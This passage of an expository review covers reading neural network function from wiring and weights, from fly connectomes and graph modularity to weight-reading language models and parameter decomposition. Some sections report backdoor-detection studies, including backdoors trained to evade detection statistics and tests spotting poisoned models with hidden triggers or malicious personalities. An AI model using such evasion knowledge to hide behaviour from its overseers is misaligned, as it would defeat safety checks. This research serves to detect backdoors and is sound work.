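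Even if connected units clearly do similar things, the cause might be uninteresting. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoder features that are active in the same passages tend to lie closer together in activation space than they would if spread evenly. Virtual weights are dot products, so these features may have larger weights between them whether or not the model uses the connection. Some of the like-to-like wiring in a transformer could therefore be interference. To check, researchers would have to ablate like-to-like connections and compare the damage with that from ablating other connections with the same weight and similar total input.

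### Small worlds and modules

Pairwise tests don't measure the overall shape of the network. Neuroscientists study that shape by treating the network as a graph, in which the units are nodes and the connections are edges. A node's degree is its number of edges.

A graph has small-world structure if it is highly clustered but any node can reach any other in a few steps. Its clustering coefficient $C$ (unrelated to the coupling coefficient) measures how often two neighbours of the same node are also connected to each other. The path length $L$ is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. Researchers compare both with their averages in randomised graphs:

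$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

If $C$ is 0.30 compared with 0.05 in the random graphs, and $L$ is 3.0 compared with 2.5, then $\sigma$ is 6 / 1.2 = 5. A network counts as small-world if its $\sigma$ is well above 1.

Modularity measures how well a graph divides into communities with many edges inside them and few between them:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \gamma\, \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

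Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $m$ is the number of edges. The term $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the expected number of edges between the two nodes if edges were placed at random while keeping every node's degree the same. The parameter $\gamma$, normally 1, controls the size of the communities. For two triangles joined by a single edge, with each triangle as a community, $Q$ is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

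Both statistics must be compared with a null model, a randomised network that keeps chosen properties of the real one. An algorithm that searches for the best communities will usually find some with a positive $Q$ even in a random graph.

The wrong null model can also make structure appear where there is none. In a layered network where units connect only to the next layer, no three units can all be connected to one another, so the clustering coefficient of the wiring is zero however the network was trained. A graph of correlations has the opposite bias. If units A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Such a graph will look more clustered than one with the same number of edges placed at random, whatever the network computes.

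### Clusters in trained weights

One line of work looks for communities in the weights themselves. The main finding of *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) is in its title. Pruning removes a network's less important weights, which leaves a sparser graph. An algorithm called spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into $k$ groups, and the normalised cut measures how cleanly they separate:

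$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. For the two triangles, the sum of $W(X_i, \bar X_i)/\text{vol}(X_i)$ is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A lower value means that less of the groups' edge weight runs between them.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) compares a trained network with 50 copies whose weights are randomly shuffled within each layer. The copies have the same weights and sparsity, so a lower n-cut in the trained network must come from how the weights are arranged. But if training leaves some neurons with mostly strong weights and others with mostly weak ones, shuffling evens out that difference too. A stricter null model would preserve each neuron's total weight.

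Wang used coupling coefficients to group attention heads into communities. One community contained all five known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating that community reduced the model's ability to copy from context by 94.7%. The weights alone were therefore enough to group heads with a shared function. The ablation result is less surprising, since removing the five induction heads should damage copying regardless of what else was in the group.

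*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a way to look for groups of units in both their weights and their activity. Each unit is represented by two points, one whose coordinates are its input and output weights and one whose coordinates are its responses under different conditions. For activity, the first step is to check whether the points differ from a single round cloud, because a clustering algorithm will divide even a round cloud into groups. The same check makes sense for the weights. If both sets of points form groups, researchers can test whether the groups contain the same units.

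### Graphs of units that are active together

Other researchers build the graph from activity and leave out the weights. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) correlated the activity of every pair of neurons in the fully connected hidden layers of small image classifiers and took the absolute values. Almost every pair in such a graph is connected, so researchers usually discard the weak edges, but the result can depend on the cut-off. Songdechakraiwut and Wu avoided choosing a single cut-off by raising it gradually and recording the values at which the graph broke into separate pieces and its loops disappeared.

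For each of three image collections, they trained 80 networks, 20 with each of three techniques that limit overfitting and 20 with none. They sorted the 80 graphs into four groups without using the labels. Purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common type in their group, was between 0.78 and 0.88. Comparing the graphs entry by entry gave a purity of only 0.32 to 0.51, probably because neuron 5 in one network does not correspond to neuron 5 in another. Some existing methods that also use the shape of the graph did better on two of the three collections.

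In a second experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu made a separate graph for each of the ten image classes and sorted the graphs into ten groups. Purity was between 0.46 and 0.57. They give 0.1 as the score for random grouping, but purity is based on the most common class in each group, so ten random groups of 20 would score about 0.2. The result is still well above chance. It shows that training methods and image classes leave recognisable patterns in the correlations, but it doesn't show how the networks distinguish the images.

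Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, make a bolder comparison with the brain in work for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They used transcoders with 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For each layer, they built a network of features that are active together across a million tokens of educational web text. According to their abstract, both models show four properties of networks in the cortex, at similar values:

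- small-world structure
- modular communities
- scale-free hubs (a few nodes have very many edges, and most have few)
- a difference between structural and functional connectivity

They conclude that predicting the next token on web text pushes a model towards an organisation that parallels the cortex.

The abstract gives no values for these properties and names no null model, so we can't tell from it how strong the parallel is. Features in the same layer have no direct connections to each other, so the graph maps only functional connectivity, despite the paper's title. Much of the structure could come from the text. Features for medical words will be active in the same passages because medical words occur together, and features for common words will be hubs. A useful control would be to build the same graph from the words in the text, without a model. If that graph had similar properties,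 finding them in the model's graph would be weak evidence about how the model is organised.

### Declaring the graph before measuring it

An anonymous 2026 workshop paper, *A Path Already Walked*, makes a general objection to results of this kind. A single transformer can yield many graphs, depending on what the researcher counts as a node and an edge, and on which prompts they use. Unless they declare these choices and a null model, claims about small-world structure or modularity "mainly report preprocessing choices". The paper proposes that every study state the following:

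| What to declare | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|
| Nodes and prompts | attention heads on computer code and features on news articles form different graphs |
| Edges, with their signs and directions | weights, correlations and patching effects can disagree, and absolute values hide inhibition |
| Threshold or density | a graph that keeps more edges has shorter paths, and as it approaches having every edge, $\sigma$ approaches 1 |
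| Null model | it should keep the architecture, the density, each node's degree and the order of the layers |
| Behaviour to predict | without one, a graph statistic can't be wrong about what the model does |

It also lists eight testable claims, each with a result that would refute it. One claim is that graph communities correspond to functions such as copying or refusal. This claim fails if the communities match independently labelled functions no better than chance. A first study might use attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges, fix the graph's density in advance, and check whether graph statistics predict the effects of new patches better than counting components does.

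*A Path Already Walked* reports no transformer experiments, so it doesn't show that any published result is an artefact. But the concern is reasonable, and some researchers already act on it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) includes graph measures for attention heads but doesn't use them as primary evidence, because they depend on how the graph is built.

### Testing communities by ablation

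Researchers can also use a graph to propose groups of units and then test them by intervening. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they used gradients to find the five MLP neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted token. They linked two neurons if both were influential on the same prompts far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. The predicted rate serves as a null model, because neurons that are influential on many prompts will often coincide by chance.

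They then divided the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons and tested them on new prompts. A community passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if keeping it preserved the prediction when they removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They always kept a few neurons that influence the prediction on a large share of prompts. They also checked that removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except those few changed the prediction, because otherwise the prediction could be preserved without the community.

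One community has six neurons in six layers and, after "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The random neurons are an easy comparison, since most neurons have little effect on any one prompt. Stronger evidence comes from keeping only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the six and four of the widely influential ones, which gave a median divergence of 0.053.

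Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. The other prompts may depend on computations involving many more neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. The graph contains no weights, so it doesn't show whether the neurons in a community are connected to each other. The neurons in the "an" community seem to work mostly in parallel, because removing any one of them does almost no damage.

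## Predicting function from the wiring

Shilov and colleagues needed 10 million prompts to find groups of neurons that contribute to the same predictions. A method that used only the wiring would need no prompts. The researcher would predict from the connections what each unit responds to, or what the whole network computes.

Neuroscientists try to predict function from wiring partly because they have complete connectomes of the fruit fly's brain but can record only part of its activity. Anyone with the weights of an artificial network can run it to see its activity on a given input. It is harder to describe what the network does without trying every possible input. Such a description would help with safety checks, since a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) may never appear in ordinary testing.

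### A model fly that detects motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) modelled 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion pathways. The connectome supplied the number of synapses in each connection, and gene expression data supplied the sign of each connection. Neither source gave the strength of a single synapse, or the response speed and resting voltage of each cell.

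The researchers assumed that cells of the same type share these properties. They set the strength of the connection from cell $j$ to cell $i$ to

$$w_{ij} = \sigma\, \alpha\, N_{ij}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $\sigma$ is the sign, and $\alpha$ is the strength of one synapse. Both $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every connection between the same two cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses between two other types could be stronger than either. With these assumptions, a model of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections had only 734 unknown numbers.

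Lappalainen and colleagues found those numbers by training the model to estimate motion in film clips. A small decoder turned the model's activity into a motion estimate. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so the modelled fly circuit had to compare past with present. The training used no recordings from flies, so the researchers could test the model against existing experiments.

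They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that did best on the task. Some cells in the fly respond more strongly when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells). The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells providing input to them do not respond selectively to motion.

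To find out which information these predictions depended on, the researchers removed some of it and repeated the comparison.

| What the model had | ON or OFF preference | Whether a cell is selective for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full connectome, parameters trained on the task | accurate | accurate |
| Full connectome, random parameters | accurate | poor |
| Individual connections and signs but no synapse counts, trained on the task | accurate | accurate, but not which direction |
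| Only which cell types connect, trained on the task | poor | poor |

ON or OFF preference probably persists with random parameters because an inhibitory connection turns a response to light into a response to dark, so the signs along the route from the eye largely determine a cell's preference. Detecting direction also requires signals from neighbouring points to arrive at different times, which depends on how fast cells respond, and the connectome doesn't show that.

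A cell's own inputs weren't enough to predict its function either. To detect direction, a cell needs inputs from several points in the visual field, arranged asymmetrically. Lappalainen and colleagues found 19 cell types with such inputs, but the models predicted that only 12 are selective for motion.

These results are much better than those for the worm, where the simulation by Randi and colleagues predicted response sizes worse than a simple average would have. But the two tests are not equally hard, because much of the fly model's success lies in predicting which of two things a cell prefers. The fly researchers also knew what the circuit is for, and their model needed that knowledge to predict direction selectivity.

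### Adding recordings to the wiring

Even the full connectome and the right task did not fully determine how the model's cells would respond. T4c cells, a subtype of T4 cell, respond to upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which the T4c cells preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the group that matched real flies did best by a small margin.

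In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, two cell types that inhibit T4c had the wrong preferences for light and dark. An experimenter who measured only T4c's preferred direction could discard those models, and in the remaining ones, both cell types would also have the right preferences.

Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks to study when wiring leaves this kind of ambiguity. They built networks that recognise handwritten digits and varied the proportion of possible connections present. For each network, they gave a second network the same connections, trained its unknown parameters on the same digits, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. A sparse network has fewer unknown connection strengths, and probably fewer ways of doing the task. When the second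 network also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in recurrent networks. They gave a "student" network the wiring of a "teacher" but not the teacher's other parameters. The student could learn the teacher's task and still have different activity, an example of degeneracy. Training the student to match recordings from a subset of the teacher's neurons removed much of the ambiguity and improved its predictions for the unrecorded neurons.

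According to their theory, the number of recordings needed depends on how many dimensions the activity has, not on the number of neurons. Suppose the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of the same five patterns. A researcher who knows the patterns can record from five well-chosen neurons, work out how much of each pattern is present, and from that calculate what the other 995 are doing. If the five neurons all took part in the patterns in the same proportions, four of the recordings would be redundant.

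### Recurrent networks with one pattern of connections

Some recurrent networks have such simple wiring that a researcher can work out their behaviour by hand. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of $N$ units whose inputs change over time according to

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij} \tanh(x_j) + I_i$$

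Here $x_i$ is the total input to unit $i$, $\tanh$ squashes it to a value between −1 and 1, $J_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $I_i$ is input from outside. The simplest structured matrix has rank one, which means that two lists of numbers, $m$ and $n$, determine all its entries:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i\, n_j}{N}$$

With these weights, the sum in the first equation becomes

$$\sum_j J_{ij} \tanh(x_j) = m_i\, \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{N} \sum_j n_j \tanh(x_j)$$

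Every unit therefore receives the same number $\kappa$, multiplied by its own $m_i$. Without outside input, any activity that doesn't follow the pattern $m$ dies away, which leaves $x_i = k\, m_i$ for some number $k$. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by $m_i$ gives

$$\dot k = -k + \frac{1}{N} \sum_j n_j \tanh(m_j\, k)$$

A single equation now describes all $N$ units. When $k$ is small, $\tanh(m_j k)$ is close to $m_j k$, so

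$$\dot k \approx \Big(\frac{m \cdot n}{N} - 1\Big)\, k$$

If the overlap $m \cdot n / N$ is below 1, a small amount of activity fades. Above 1, it grows until $\tanh$ levels off, and the network settles at a positive or negative value of $k$.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, half with $m_i = 1$ and half with $m_i = -1$, and every $n_i$ is $2m_i$. The overlap is 2, and the equation becomes $\dot k = -k + 2\tanh k$, which is stable at about 1.9 and −1.9. The network therefore has two opposite patterns of activity. It can store one bit because it stays in whichever pattern a brief input sets. If every $n_i$ were $0.5m_i$, the overlap would be 0.5, and activity would decay to zero after the input ended. A researcher can predict this from $m$ and $n$ without running the network. Recording a single unit also reveals the whole state, because if one unit with $m_i = 1$ is at 1.9, the others with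 $m_i = 1$ must be at 1.9 too, and those with $m_i = -1$ must be at −1.9.

The list $n$ also describes the outside input to which the network is sensitive, and $m$ describes its response. If $m$ and $n$ don't overlap, the network produces no activity of its own along $m$, but an input that resembles $n$ makes $\kappa$ positive, and the network responds with the pattern $m$. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed networks for four tasks in this way. A rank-two network was enough for a task in which a cue determines which of two stimuli the network should use.

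These networks also contain random connections of unknown value, which scatter the activity of individual units around the predicted pattern and weaken that pattern. If the random connections are strong enough, the activity becomes chaotic. The prediction therefore works best when the structured part of the wiring is strong compared with the random part.

Real connectomes are more complicated. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, broke the connections among 18,028 neurons in the fly's central brain into rank-one pieces. The strongest pieces accounted for more of the wiring than they would in a random matrix. By their measure, the effective number of pieces was 0.18 times the number of neurons, compared with 0.5 times for a random matrix. That is still more than 3,000 pieces, and no one could work through an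 equation with that many interacting variables as in the example above.

Clark and colleagues derived a formula for how many dimensions the activity has in networks with many pieces. This number depends on only two properties of the wiring, the variance of the connection strengths and the effective number of pieces. It could help an experimenter decide how many neurons to record, by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's argument, but it doesn't reveal what the network computes.

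### Layers whose outputs are quadratic

In feedforward networks, the nonlinearity is the main obstacle to reading function from weights. Ostojic and Fusi note that in a linear network, the arrangement of the input and readout vectors fully determines how inputs become outputs. An ordinary MLP layer lacks this property because the input affects which units are active.

A bilinear MLP is nonlinear but keeps much of the algebra. Each of its units takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them together. If unit $k$ has the vectors $w_k$ and $v_k$, and contributes to an output with weight $c_k$, the output is

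$$y = \sum_k c_k\, (w_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot x) = x^{\top} B\, x, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k c_k \big(w_k v_k^{\top} + v_k w_k^{\top}\big)$$

The matrix $B$ depends only on the weights. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the output is a sum of separate terms:

$$y = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

An input raises the output if it lies along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. For example, a single unit with $w = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $c = 1$ computes $x_1 x_2$. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

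$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

If each input is either 1 or −1, this unit tests whether the inputs are equal, outputting 1 if they are and −1 if they aren't. Its eigenvectors show this, since one is the direction in which the inputs are equal and the other is the direction in which they differ.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this to trained networks and found that a few interpretable eigenvectors often dominate an output, in both image classifiers and small language models. For an image classifier's first layer, a person can view each eigenvector as an image.

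The method is exact for one layer, but its usefulness depends on knowing what the directions in the layer's input mean. Stacking layers also makes the algebra harder, since two bilinear layers produce products of four inputs instead of two. Many current language models use a similar layer that passes one of the two dot products through a further nonlinearity, so its outputs are no longer quadratic.

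### Describing features from their weights

For an ordinary language model, the nearest equivalent is describing transcoder features from their weights. Dunefsky and colleagues did this by hand for the surname feature in GPT-2. *Circuit Insights* presents an automatic version called WeightLens, which works through the model from the first layer to the last.

For each feature, WeightLens multiplies the encoder vector by the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens with unusually high scores (for GPT-2, at least 4 standard deviations from the average). It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds the tokens that describe those features. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. Another version also lists the tokens that the feature promotes in the output.

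Because of the last step, WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone, although it needs no dataset. The researchers added the step because connections that look strong from their weights often have no effect in a particular context, and some large virtual weights are interference.

WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers used a language model to score the descriptions of about 250 features per layer in Gemma. The WeightLens descriptions were generally clearer than those based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and new text written to fit them was more likely to activate the feature. They did worse on purity, which measures whether a feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit its description. A list of tokens can be accurate and still leave out much of what activates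 the feature.

Most failures involve features that depend on context. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a description falls in the middle layers and partly recovers later. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma responds when words such as "this" or "former" refer to something the text has already mentioned. A list of tokens can't describe this feature, because the same word activates it in one sentence and not in another. The researchers found this pattern by running the model on text and tracing which earlier words reached the feature through attention heads.

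Later layers contain some features that are easy to read, such as ones that predict "for" after "apologize". When WeightLens fails, activation-based methods also tend to give poor descriptions, so part of the problem may be that some features have no simple meaning.

### Training a language model to read weights

A person can read a few hundred token scores, but not thousands of weights at once. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights instead. It read one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, not counting token embeddings. Each transformer had learned a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to ten classes.

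Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could calculate a small network's output from its weights. When it had to do all the steps of an MLP layer at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%. Guessing from the layer's input without using the MLP weights gives 45.1%, so the language model had learned a shortcut. The researchers then had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the remaining steps to ordinary code. With this help, it predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy.

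The 99% result shows that a language model can learn to calculate with weights, but ordinary code can do the same multiplications exactly. Calculating a network's output also doesn't explain how the network works.

In the second part, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer 17 fixed questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through attention. The networks it trained on had deliberate but harmless abnormalities, and none had a backdoor. They then used 13 of the questions to score 100 new networks, half of which had a backdoor that made a trigger token produce a chosen class.

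They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored network is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the oracle with the better of the researchers' two hand-designed statistics, which measures how strong and concentrated the attention path is.

| Backdoor | Weight oracle | Attention statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
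| The same, trained to look normal to the statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but 50 times weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic is slightly better than the oracle on the backdoor it suits, but close to chance on the last two. The oracle's best accuracy is lower, but its accuracy varies less across backdoors, which is an advantage when the type of backdoor is unknown.

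In a separate test with only the first kind of backdoor, the oracle reached 0.93. At one setting it caught 94% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 198 clean ones. The oracle could help decide which networks to examine first, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

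Kabra and colleagues also tried starting the oracle from the model that had learned to do the multiplications, which reduced its overall AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. The two skills are apparently quite different, because most of the questions concern the size and shape of the weight matrices and can be answered without simulation. They accept that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism. They did not test whether a small purpose-built detector, trained on the same networks, would do as well as a language model.

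### General models as weight readers

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from small networks' raw weights what they had been trained to do. As far as is known, Astra had not been trained specifically for this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day Alan Turing Institute project that checked the result. The team gave Astra the weights of four networks that play simple video games, each with about 17,000 weights. Astra had no way to run the networks, but it named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, its answers were no better than chance.

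Astra was therefore using the weights, but mostly those in the first layer. The games take place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt labels each cell's inputs as the player, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. If an object never appears in a cell, training doesn't strengthen the weights from that input. So a heat map of the first layer is almost a picture of the game board, and a person can recognise the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

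Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three other games. In one, the player whacks moles that pop up from nine holes. Astra found the three-by-three grid of holes in every run and named the game Whac-A-Mole. But it inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to choose the action that normally does nothing. In another game, a ship fires at a falling asteroid, and Astra never noticed that the bullets came from the ship. It worked out an unusual rule in only one of three attempts at a shooting game. It reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row and "up" and "down" still have strong weights, those actions must do something other than move the player.

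The Turing group also tested whether Astra could find a tampered language model by reading its weights as text, again without running code. In every test it chose between two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which of two 190-million-parameter models had harmful examples throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Which had harmful examples only in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
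| Which of two small add-ons to an 800-million-parameter model had a malicious personality | 23 of 32 |
| Which of two add-ons had a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. The score of 23 of 32 is more convincing, since guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the test reused the same four add-ons. Astra never identified a trigger or described what a tampered model would do. In the first task, it noticed that training had changed some rare tokens and concluded that they were the trigger. They were probably part of the gibberish the model had learned to produce after the real trigger.

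In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Ahmed removed the helpful labels that the game networks had. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and asked what images they classify. The model was good at local calculations. It correctly estimated from one network's stored averages that the network had received only three training updates.

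The model was much less reliable at inferring meaning. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, but it also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. A satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy has a feature that responds most to trees. The model correctly linked this feature to one of the outputs but interpreted that output as "frog".

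Ahmed's most informative test changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. Vehicles are normally at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9, and he moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the vehicle and animal groups in their new positions, so it had read that structure from the weights. But it named the classes in the usual order, which it remembered from CIFAR-10, and it misidentified all nine pairs that it interpreted. For example, it took the outputs for automobile and truck to be deer and horse.

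Ahmed ran most tests only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Models do better when they can analyse weights with code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) lets them use code but not run the network. Its ten reading tasks include naming the environment in which a small network was trained, finding induction heads in a transformer without its embeddings, and identifying the concept that fine-tuning has taught a model. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. However, some of the tasks have known methods. Elhage and colleagues had already shown how to recognise copying heads by multiplying matrices.

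In another set of tasks in the same benchmark, the model has to decide whether a network lacks a skill or has the skill but it is blocked, so that a small edit could restore it. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50, which is about as good as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

### Predicting accuracy and recovering an algorithm

Researchers have had much more success predicting just a single property of a network. Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), whose work Kabra and colleagues cite, predicted the accuracy of trained networks from statistics of their weights, without running the networks on any data, and achieved an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. WeightWatcher, another method that Ahmed describes, uses the spectra of weight matrices to predict how well models will do on new data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider field that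 includes this work.

Such a prediction needs no knowledge of what the network computes. Suppose we move every output of a ten-class image classifier with 82% accuracy to a different position, as in Ahmed's test, but leave the labels as they were. Each layer still contains the same numbers, so a predictor that uses only their average, spread and range will still predict 82%. But the network now misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly, so its accuracy is at most 18%.

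The predictor works because ordinary training doesn't produce networks like this. Among networks trained in similar ways, weight statistics probably reveal how long and how well each one was trained, and accuracy follows from that. Kabra and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from collections of small models, and that nobody has checked whether the result holds for large language models.

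Recovering a network's algorithm means finding a procedure that a person can follow and that gives the network's output on every input. Goworek and colleagues achieved this for one unusual kind of network. Astra wrote the weights of a Breakout-playing network directly, without training. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. The researchers then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in separate sessions, to translate the weights into a short program. Both could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network.

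The two programs gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. They also describe the same mechanism. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four compute where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. The same approach worked for three weaker networks written by other language models, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

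All four networks began as plans that a language model turned into weights, so each had a short program to recover. Goworek and colleagues also describe a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. Nearly all its weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08 compared with 10 in Astra's, and its computation is probably spread over many units.

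## Breaking the weights into readable parts

The Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues turned into a short program had only 815 nonzero weights. Ordinary training makes almost every weight nonzero, and a single behaviour may depend on many of them. To get weights that people can read, researchers have either split the weight matrices of an existing model into simple parts, so that only a few parts matter on any one input, or trained a new model whose weights are mostly zero.

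### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

The simplest part of a weight matrix reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. If it reads with the vector $V$ and writes the vector $U$, it turns an input $x$ into $U\,(V \cdot x)$. As a matrix, this part is $U V^{\top}$, which has rank one, like the recurrent networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied. Parameter decomposition rebuilds each weight matrix as a sum of these parts, which researchers call subcomponents:

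$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries of the matrix are nonzero. On the input (1, 1), the part that reads (1, −1) computes 1 − 1 = 0 and contributes nothing, so the other part alone gives the correct output, (4, 4). On the input (1, −1), only the part that reads (1, −1) contributes. If the network's inputs always lie along one of these two directions, each input needs only one part. Splitting the matrix by columns would also give two rank-one parts, but both inputs would need both parts.

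A decomposition can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Superposition makes this useful, since a layer with 768 dimensions may contain thousands of mechanisms that the model rarely uses at the same time.

### What makes a good decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for one that meets four aims:

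- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

For the first aim, the method tracks the remainder, the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. Training makes the remainder small, and the method always treats it as unnecessary to the model.

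The next two aims require a measure of what the model needs. A second network, which they train together with the subcomponents, gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength. If $g$ is 0, multiplying the subcomponent by any number from 0 to 1 should make no difference to the output. In general, the multiplier, or mask, is

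$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

where $r$ is free to take any value in its range. Training penalises high importances, and it also penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked model and the original.

Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of removals is much stricter than requiring it to stay the same when all the unimportant parts are removed at once. Two subcomponents that cancel each other, like the contributions of 3 and −3 in the earlier example, would look unimportant if researchers only removed them together. The stricter rule counts both as important because removing just one changes the output.

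The rule also excludes decompositions that only memorise the training data. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for each training text, designed to give the right output on that text alone. The output would be correct with only the matching part switched on, but the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. This decomposition fails the rule because partly switching on the parts for other texts spoils the output.

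Another benefit is that explanations of the model's behavior on single texts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one text and another set accounts for its output on a different text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

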